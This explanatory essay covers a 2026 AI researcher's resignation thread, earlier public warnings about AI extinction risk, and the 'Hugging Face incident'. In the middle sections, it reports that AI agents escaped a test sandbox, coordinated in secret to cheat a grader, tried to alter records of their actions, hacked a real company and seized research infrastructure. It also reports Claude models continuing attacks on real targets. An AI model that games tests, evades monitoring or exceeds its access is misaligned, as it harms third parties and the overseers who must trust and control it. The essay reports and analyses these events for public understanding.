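# How Jacob Coxon's resignation thread spread, and the "preference cascade" over AI risk, autumn 2026

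## Jacob Coxon and the AI researchers who gave warnings before him

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days the posts had more than 100 million views, by X's count. This surprised even reporters who cover the industry, because hardly anyone outside the field had heard of Coxon, and far better-known researchers had been giving similar warnings since 2023.

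Coxon had worked at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and at Anthropic, which makes a rival called Claude. Both are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable AI models (Google DeepMind is another). Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and the company has since pitched itself as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading developers, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did so in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

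### Coxon's career

Coxon is British and studied mathematics at Cambridge. He joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o and other major projects, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He has said he chose Anthropic for its reputation on safety. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reports that he did pretraining research at both companies, which makes models more capable, and that he switched to research on making them safer only a week before resigning.

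Coxon's background is a little unusual because he had helped to build the technology he was warning about. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, a TIME interview reprinted by the newspaper The Bhutanese, Booth (2026) points out that many of the most prominent people who have left frontier labs with a public warning worked on safety. Asked about regrets, Coxon answered "Definitely", and added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. He told Booth that he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and that nobody had it under control, not because of any single discovery.

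Coxon's work doesn't divide perfectly between the two kinds, though. At OpenAI he also co-authored *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper on interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which are normally too numerous and tangled for anyone to follow what they do. Gao and colleagues trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (in the sparsest models, only about one in 1,000 was not), then deleted every part that a given task didn't need. For the task of closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, 12 components and 9 connections remained, few enough for a person to trace by hand. Across their tasks, the remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those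 in ordinary models of comparable quality.

However, Gao and colleagues could not get the method to work well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they thought models of this kind were unlikely ever to match frontier models. So when Coxon asked lab researchers in the thread whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", he had worked on that problem himself and knew it was unsolved.

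Coxon left Anthropic after only about four months. Staff there must stay six months before they own any of the shares in their pay package, so he gave up all of his, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) the day after the thread. Many people suspect that warnings from AI companies double as advertising, because a technology dangerous enough to end humanity sounds very valuable. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds equity in OpenAI, however, so giving up his shares answers that suspicion only for Anthropic.

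Coxon's financial sacrifice can't explain much of the thread's early spread. The thread does not mention equity, and the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios broke the story about the shares.

### The ideas behind the warning

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers feed the model an enormous amount of text and have it repeatedly guess what comes next. After each batch of guesses, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Over time, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning. Later stages of training teach it to follow instructions.

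Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. This is hard because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than being written line by line, and a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere. Coxon told Axios that models recognising when they are being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it looks.

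Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built it, but both of Coxon's former employers expect they might.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. If this happens quickly, a lab could go from models its staff roughly understand to models they don't much sooner than earlier progress would suggest. Coxon's evidence that something like this is near comes mainly from mathematics. OpenAI had just announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once for 88 hours. Coxon told Booth that he feared a feedback loop if similar progress reached AI research.

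One can disagree with that extrapolation, because a good research direction in AI is harder to recognise than a correct proof, and success at proofs doesn't guarantee success at research. But Coxon was not the only one worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a blog post that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote two days before the thread. He wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky, and that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all the companies. Pachocki is far more senior than Coxon, and was saying that his own company's main line of research could go badly wrong.

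### Earlier warnings, 2023 to 2026

Researchers had expressed this sort of concern before any of the famous resignations. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who work on machine learning, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, Nolan reports. These numbers got little attention outside the field.

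Next came Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the "godfather of AI", who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He told The New York Times that he had once believed general AI was decades away but no longer did. He has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) stresses how early this was, when ChatGPT was about five months old and the public was mostly astonished by AI rather than angry about it.

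Later in 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both signed it. The later surprise is odd because the heads of both Coxon's employers had signed this statement three years before he told the public that people building AI thought it might kill everyone. Coxon made the same point himself when critics called him a "doomer", telling Booth that people only had to look at what the chief executives had said in public.

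Two of OpenAI's most senior researchers left in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, resigned amid disputes over how much priority safety should get, six months after OpenAI's board had briefly removed Altman. Sutskever said very little in public about his reasons. He then founded Safe Superintelligence, which he wanted to keep out of the market so that it would not get "stuck in a competitive rat race". TIME described the implied comparison with OpenAI as his strongest public criticism of the company up to then, though it was extremely mild as a warning to the general public.

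Jan Leike, who had jointly led the OpenAI team responsible for aligning superintelligence, was much blunter. On leaving, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing resources to that work, but Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman thanked him and said that OpenAI was committed to doing more. That August, Altman restated the promise as at least 20% for safety efforts across the whole company, according to TIME. Leike's post had 6.1 million views.

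Leike then went to Anthropic to lead alignment work. Until 2026, people who thought one lab careless tended to join or found another that they thought would be more careful. Anthropic began that way, and Safe Superintelligence followed. TIME observed that each new entrant had so far only sped up the race. Coxon had made the same move when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, but when he left Anthropic he was leaving the industry altogether, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

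Anthropic had mostly escaped public rebukes from departing staff. One exception was Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from its safeguards team in February 2026 and posted a letter on X warning that "the world is in peril". The post reached about 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Sharma's letter was quite different from Coxon's thread, however. The Global News article *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called it cryptic. Sharma was proud of his time at Anthropic, and the peril he described came from a series of crises that included AI and bioterrorism.

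A further warning, a letter that more than 1,000 lab employees signed in July 2026, belongs with the events of that summer.

### How far each warning travelled

Lichtenberg gives view counts for Leike, Sharma and Coxon, but not for Sutskever. Hinton spoke through a newspaper and the 2023 statement was a text for people to sign, so neither has an obvious equivalent to a view count.

| Date | Who | Position | Warning | Views on X |
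|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Leading researcher at Google | General AI may be much closer than he had thought | No comparable count |
| 2023 | Center for AI Safety statement | Signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic | Extinction risk should be a global priority | No comparable count |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI | Little in public; later a remark about a "rat race" | No figure given |
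| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Joint head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team | OpenAI puts products ahead of safety | 6.1 million |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Member of Anthropic's safeguards team | The world is in peril, from AI and other crises | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, four months at Anthropic | Labs are racing to superintelligence and gambling with lives | Over 100 million within days |

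X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for several views and may not have read to the end. The totals may also cover different periods. Lichtenberg doesn't say when Leike's total dates from, and if it had accumulated over two years, the gap in the first few days was wider than the table suggests. The comparison with Sharma is firmer. Coxon's post passed 90 million views in less than 24 hours, while Sharma's took 48 hours to reach about 1 million, and X's counting method can't plausibly account for a gap that large.

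The comparison is weaker on what the warnings claimed. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which seems too strong. Leike's best-known line is a complaint about priorities at one company, and a reader could take it as an ordinary workplace dispute. Coxon accused both leading labs, named death as the outcome he feared, and gave a date for it. His warning may have spread further partly because it was easier to understand and more alarming. But this can't be the full explanation either, because the 2023 statement used the word "extinction" and carried the chief executives' signatures.

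Seniority doesn't explain the attention Coxon received either. If it did, Hinton and Sutskever should have drawn far more than a 27-year-old whom few people outside the labs could have named. Past warnings had also given the public some reason to dismiss new ones. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Newport uses the anecdote to show that such claims from former staff had precedents. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, began an article about Coxon with "Another day, another doomsday AI post" after the post had passed 150 million views.

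Gizmodo said it was "gobsmacked" that such old news could cause such a reaction. Coxon did not claim to have revealed a secret. When Wired asked him why his statement had drawn so much attention and so many similar ones had not, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to what AI models had been doing over the summer.

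## The Hugging Face incident and public anger at AI companies, summer 2026

In summer 2026, AI models got into real organisations' computer systems without permission while taking tests of hacking ability. Labs run these tests to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. OpenAI disclosed one case, which became known as the Hugging Face incident, on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three of its own on 30 July. Nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

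Earlier warnings had mostly been about systems that did not exist yet. By September, anyone who wondered what the concern was about could read the companies' own accounts of the Hugging Face incident.

### What the companies disclosed, and what they paused

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had caught an intruder in part of its systems earlier that week, and that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that works through a task by itself, using programs and tools. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. The company did not know whose agents they were, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

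Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) said that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had been taking a test called ExploitGym with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

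The models were cheating on an exam, which is close to what people who worry about alignment had been describing for years, though it may sound less alarming than a bid for freedom. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, argues that labs train models to pursue goals with determination, and that a determined model whose goals don't quite match ours could do catastrophic harm. This argument doesn't require the model to hate anyone or want to be free.

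On 26 August, OpenAI published a fuller and considerably more damaging account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company acknowledged that an internal team had seen agents communicating without authorisation and reaching the internet as early as late May, and that some early signs should have led to a faster response. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. The agents had also taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Some agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing, but too few to stop it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

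Anthropic reviewed its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

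The circumstances were different from OpenAI's. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it wasn't. Claude therefore mostly took the real systems it found for part of the exercise. This is a decent excuse, but it doesn't cover Opus 4.7, an older model that recognised its target was real and carried on anyway. A newer research model stopped once it realised the same thing.

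At first Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. On 4 August, before that paper appeared, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic later added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

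Both labs also stopped some of their work, much of it reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and shifts towards whatever scores well, so it can learn to cheat if cheating scores well.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | From late July; staff restarted them case by case, and many were still off on 18 August |
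| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Tests of hacking ability | From 23 July; running again by 31 August under stricter rules |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; most of it was running again by 31 August |

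In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was slowing Astra, a forthcoming model, because of both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Astra had played no part in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

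These pauses were limited and voluntary. They still mattered for what came later, because critics had been demanding that the labs slow down, and now OpenAI was publicly doing so. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same article listed four people who had recently left OpenAI after holding senior roles in ethics, safety or alignment, so departures like Coxon's were not rare that summer.

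### The staff letter of 28 July

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the frontier labs published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki.

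The letter asked for the ability to slow AI development if necessary, but did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains. Although they disagreed about much else, the signers were worried about recursive self-improvement and said that no company or country wants to slow down alone while its rivals carry on.

The number of signatures grew in the days after publication. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list from the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, including anonymous ones, which fits the usual "more than 1,100". Nolan (2026) reported a higher figure the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison counted 1,324 by 2 August. On the first day, 267 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.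 This suggests that a fair number of lab employees still saw a downside to saying this publicly, even with their own chief executive or chief scientist on the list, though some may simply value their privacy.

Most staff did not sign the open letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reproduced a tally by Andrew Trask in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its DeepMind lab. These figures are rough because the totals came from LinkedIn. Mowshowitz added that the best-known people had signed at a much higher rate.

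The hack probably made people more willing to sign on to a worry they already had, rather than prompting the letter itself. Lichtenberg describes the letter as coming after the escape, and the dates are consistent with it being a response. But the letter's argument is about automated research and doesn't depend on a break-in at Hugging Face. The organisers may also have started before the hack, since a single week would have been a short time to collect more than a thousand signatures from rival companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connects the letter to the hack, and reports that Sam Altman said he had felt this security breach "viscerally", unlike any before it. Altman later told a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace AI development so that society had time to adapt.

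Anthropic's incidents can't have influenced most of the signers, because the public only learned of them two days after the letter came out. Anthropic itself had identified all three by 24 July.

### How the news travelled

The first reports treated the break-in as a cybersecurity story. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described it as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. Readers at that point had good reason to think a human criminal was behind the agents.

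OpenAI's announcement the next day turned the story into general news. The German broadcaster DW covered it using reports from three international news agencies (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), and the American public radio network NPR had an explainer out by 23 July. The word "rogue" was widely used and drew an objection almost at once. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told the news site Straight Arrow that this framing let OpenAI blame the model when it could have admitted "we messed up with our experiment" (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). Jake Williams, a cybersecurity specialist, similarly argued that a model that did these things had not been properly contained, and that containing it was OpenAI's job (James, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

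Reporters and rival executives also wanted more information from OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, dodged questions about the incident at a media event, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction of the attack with OpenAI's seven-bullet update.

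The story grew in August, mostly because of an outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary under the same title that they had about 1,300 agent transcripts to work from, including the models' written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were meant to work separately, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

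Most disturbingly, the agents worked together for days to make their cheating look legitimate, including by trying to alter records of their own actions. They wrongly believed that an automatic grader would fail them if it could tell they had cheated. Some agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the grader worked. But the agents were mainly concerned with the grader, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

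OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, so the investigators did not judge OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, and they could not say much about the earlier activity in May and June. They took no payment from OpenAI. I would trust their account of the agents more than anyone else's, but I would give it almost no weight in judging the company.

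The new figures made the incident look larger. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the 700 with the earlier belief that "one or two agents" had taken part. That contrast partly confuses agents with models, because a single model can run as hundreds of agents at once, and OpenAI had said from the start that more than one model was involved. But hundreds of agents pooling their work is much stranger than one program misbehaving. By 29 August, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) had ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI.

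Politicians noticed too. On 3 September, five days before Coxon's thread, the lead sponsors of several state frontier AI laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Like OpenAI, they used the phrase "warning shot".

### Patel's retelling and the argument over its language

A 91-page report about AI agents will get far fewer readers than Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast on AI. On 29 August, Patel published a "plain English" account that told the incident as narrative history, in which three secret AI "civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI over three months. He called two of the important agents Philip and Alexander, after the kings of Macedon, and called agents that ended their own runs to help the others "kamikaze watchers".

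Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, replied the next day that the account was "dangerously misleading". Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that OpenAI needed far better testing and containment, but objected to describing the agents as though they had inner lives. According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, Seth thought this could distract people from OpenAI's lax precautions and lead them to conclude that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights. Seth's post had 1.3 million views by early September, when *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reproduced it. That was more than Sharma's resignation letter got in its first two days, but far fewer than Coxon's thread got.

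Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, took Seth's side. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), he complained that Patel had blended sound material with nonsense so thoroughly that readers could not separate them. The economist Christian Catalini objected for a different reason. He thought the real cause was the race between labs, which rewards speed and punishes anything that slows them down, including security, and that a story about agents that wanted to escape drew readers' attention away from this.

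Patel answered in an addendum that the agents had called themselves a "collective", organised hierarchies and knowingly given up their own chances for a shared goal. Patel saw no value in avoiding words like intention and motivation when the behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped Patel with the essay, took a more modest position in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). Mallen agreed that the agents aren't human but said it was extremely hard to describe the incident without such language.

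Much of this dispute is about wording, because both sides accept that the agents coordinated, cheated and broke into Hugging Face. Axios quotes Seth as saying that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". That comparison has problems too, because nobody wrote code telling these agents to set up a message board, and OpenAI didn't predict that they would. The software engineer Goedecke argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that talking about agents' goals and plans helps people anticipate what they will do next. If so, there is a practical case for talking that way, whether or not agents are conscious.

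Seth and Catalini's argument about responsibility is stronger. A reader who finished Patel's essay thinking mainly about fallen civilisations could easily miss that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. Some details also became less accurate as the story spread. Axios reported in its summary that 1,200 agents hacked Hugging Face, but the investigators found that about 700 had joined the attack.

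### An economist who changed his mind

Joshua Gans, an economist who writes about AI, is a useful case because he had said in advance what would change his mind. He had been an optimist who was sympathetic to the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and he doubted the well-known scenario in which an AI wipes out humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal.

Gans argued that the feared harms could only come from very powerful AI, which would probably also be very useful, so stopping early because of a theory would give up large benefits. He concluded that society should wait for evidence of real harm and then respond firmly. This policy only works if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe and the people who promised to respond do so.

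In *It's worse*, published on 30 August, Gans (2026) accepted the second condition outright, writing that "when the evidence presents itself, we need to update our beliefs". After reading the METR and Redwood analysis, he thought that moment had come, much faster than he had imagined, and that there were no good options for dealing with it. Hundreds of agents had worked together to find out whether they could get away with cheating. He was far more troubled that some of them had given up their own results to help the others, a detail he took from Patel. He also found it ironic that the agents' efforts to avoid detection were unnecessary, because OpenAI had no real checks in place.

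Gans wrote this nine days before Coxon's thread, so the thread can't have influenced him. By his own account, he changed his view after seeing new evidence. He didn't claim to have been hiding his fears until it became safe to admit them. It's unclear how far the evidence alone persuaded him, because he also quoted Patel's essay at length and urged his readers to read it. He is also just one economist, with an unusually explicit rule for changing his mind, so his case doesn't show how many other people did the same.

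### Data centres

Most Americans had probably never heard of METR, but many had strong feelings about data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and people who live near a proposed site often worry that it will raise their bills.

Lichtenberg thinks this anger helps explain Coxon's reach, and cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate" and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area, more than oppose nuclear plants. Lichtenberg calls the Reuters/Ipsos survey "recent" but gives no exact dates or sample sizes for any of the three, so readers can't calculate their margins of error. Sampling error is still unlikely to explain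 such large majorities from three separate pollsters.

The questions differ, though, because a person could oppose a nearby data centre but be happy for another state to have it, or could accept new data centres as long as companies built them more slowly.

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes. Over the summer Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both moved to pause or restrict data centre development, though each had previously welcomed the industry. Lichtenberg quotes reporting by Politico that some technology leaders privately feared a political crisis that would last into 2028.

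None of these polls included a question about losing control of AI, so they can't be used to measure how many people fear extinction. Someone who opposes a data centre over a higher electricity bill may think AI is useful but the data centre is in the wrong place, or that AI is overpriced and will never threaten anybody.

The turn against data centres also came months before the Hugging Face incident, so the incident did not cause it. Lichtenberg reports that opinion trackers from Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all show an even three-way split becoming majority opposition in February and March 2026. Sharma's letter on leaving Anthropic came out at the same time, but it spread much less widely than Coxon's thread. If anger about data centres was enough to spread an AI researcher's warning around the world, it was not yet strong enough in February.

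Public anger could still have helped the thread spread in September. People who already resented AI companies had a reason to pass on an insider's accusation that those companies were gambling with lives, whether or not they also feared extinction. The thread's view count on X doesn't show how many of them had that fear.

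## The thread of 8 September and how it reached more than 160 million views

Coxon posted the thread at 5:04 pm Pacific time on Tuesday, 8 September 2026. It is about 340 words long and contains no documents or statistics. Within 20 hours, X had displayed the opening post more than 100 million times.

### The seven posts

Coxon began by announcing that he had resigned that day after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. The three-year figure is accurate but easy to misread, because he spent only about four months of that time at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, had a headline about what he had seen in three years at "the lab". Accounts differ slightly on when he joined Anthropic.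 Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, gives May, which fits the four months Coxon has mentioned, while the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats a report that it was July.

Coxon then told readers not to underestimate the technology. He wrote that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and gain "real power and resources", and that everyone has already seen progress in each of these areas. His point about progress is fair, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and taken over some of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI had just announced its Navier–Stokes result. But breaking into one company is much less than being able to hack anything, and the only reason Coxon gives for expecting the rest is that progress isn't slowing.

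Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, does not accept that step. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* argues that models are superhuman at mathematics and software but still weak at intuition and creativity. Lambert expects AI agents to speed up AI research, but by less than people at the labs think, because humans will still have to build the models and decide who gets the computing power.

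Most headlines used a sentence from the third post, where Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He is reporting other people's belief rather than making his own forecast. The word "could" is compatible with quite a low probability, and he gives no number.

In the same post he tried to head off the suspicion that this was all marketing. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things for the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he was right, they had been playing down their fears in public. But he named nobody and described no conversation, so readers had to take his word for it.

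The public record fits a mild version of Coxon's claim, in which leaders give the number but soften the outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the outlet a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and that Elon Musk had put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%. "Really, really badly" is a much gentler phrase than "kill us all", and a reader could take it to mean mass unemployment. A stronger version of the claim, in which leaders privately think the odds are much worse than they tell journalists, cannot be checked from outside.

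In the fourth post, Coxon explains why people keep building AI despite the risk of extinction, and he gives a different reason for each company. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. This is slightly at odds with the third post, which says that "the people building AI" earnestly fear extinction. If many people at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes, that description can't cover everyone at both labs, and Coxon doesn't say how many people he means. Lambert thinks a substantial group of lab employees hold views similar to Coxon's, but isn't sure they are a majority.

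Coxon called joining this race a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch from its Slack, an office chat program. He wrote that choosing to "speedrun alignment" (gamers speedrun a game by finishing it as fast as possible) should require extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. This is probably the strongest argument in the thread, because it holds even if extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could still object to a few companies taking it on everyone else's behalf.

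The sixth post is more hopeful than most of the coverage suggests. Coxon was optimistic about coordination, and thought that warning shots like the Hugging Face incident had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace. He was less optimistic about other countries, and thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

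He ended by asking researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions". This was the thread's only direct request, and just a few thousand people worldwide could act on it.

### What Coxon left out

The thread never explains how powerful AI would lead to everybody's death, so readers can't judge the argument from it alone. Geudens, who writes a newsletter about running AI on one's own hardware, complained that the thread jumps from "very powerful" to "kills everybody". That's a reasonable complaint about 340 words on X, though the missing steps weren't secret. Axios set out the main ones the next day. People could use AI to design biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, or an autonomous system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. The danger grows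 if AI improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Readers may still find these steps unconvincing.

The thread also contains no evidence of wrongdoing. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted screenshots, emails or at least one occasion when leaders saw a warning sign and ignored it. She quotes the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who pointed out that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public.

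Coxon seems to have had nothing of that kind to reveal about Anthropic. He told Axios on 9 September that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He worried about what would come later, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes looked like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead.

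When Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", he meant that taking part in the race is irresponsible however carefully a company behaves day to day. Most people would read the sentence as an accusation that Anthropic had broken its own rules or hidden something. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* correctly points out that Coxon did not call either lab's safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. His position is coherent, and documents would do little to prove or disprove it, but it is a weaker claim than many of the people sharing the thread probably thought they were sharing.

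Forlini's other complaint was that Coxon doesn't tell the public what to do. This is only half right, since Coxon did mention agreements between labs and a temporary ban. But he didn't say what a ban would cover, who would enforce it or what would end it. It was other people on social media who urged readers to call their legislators.

Finally, Coxon didn't mention money, although the Anthropic shares he had given up were his best answer to the charge that he was advertising the company. The OpenAI equity he kept is harder to interpret. Its value would presumably fall if the thread led to a ban on improving models, but might rise if the thread only convinced investors of AI's power.

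### Replies from inside the labs

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied about 83 minutes after the opening post, based on the posting times encoded in the two posts' ID numbers. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his reply, which said that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that the company still lacked a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

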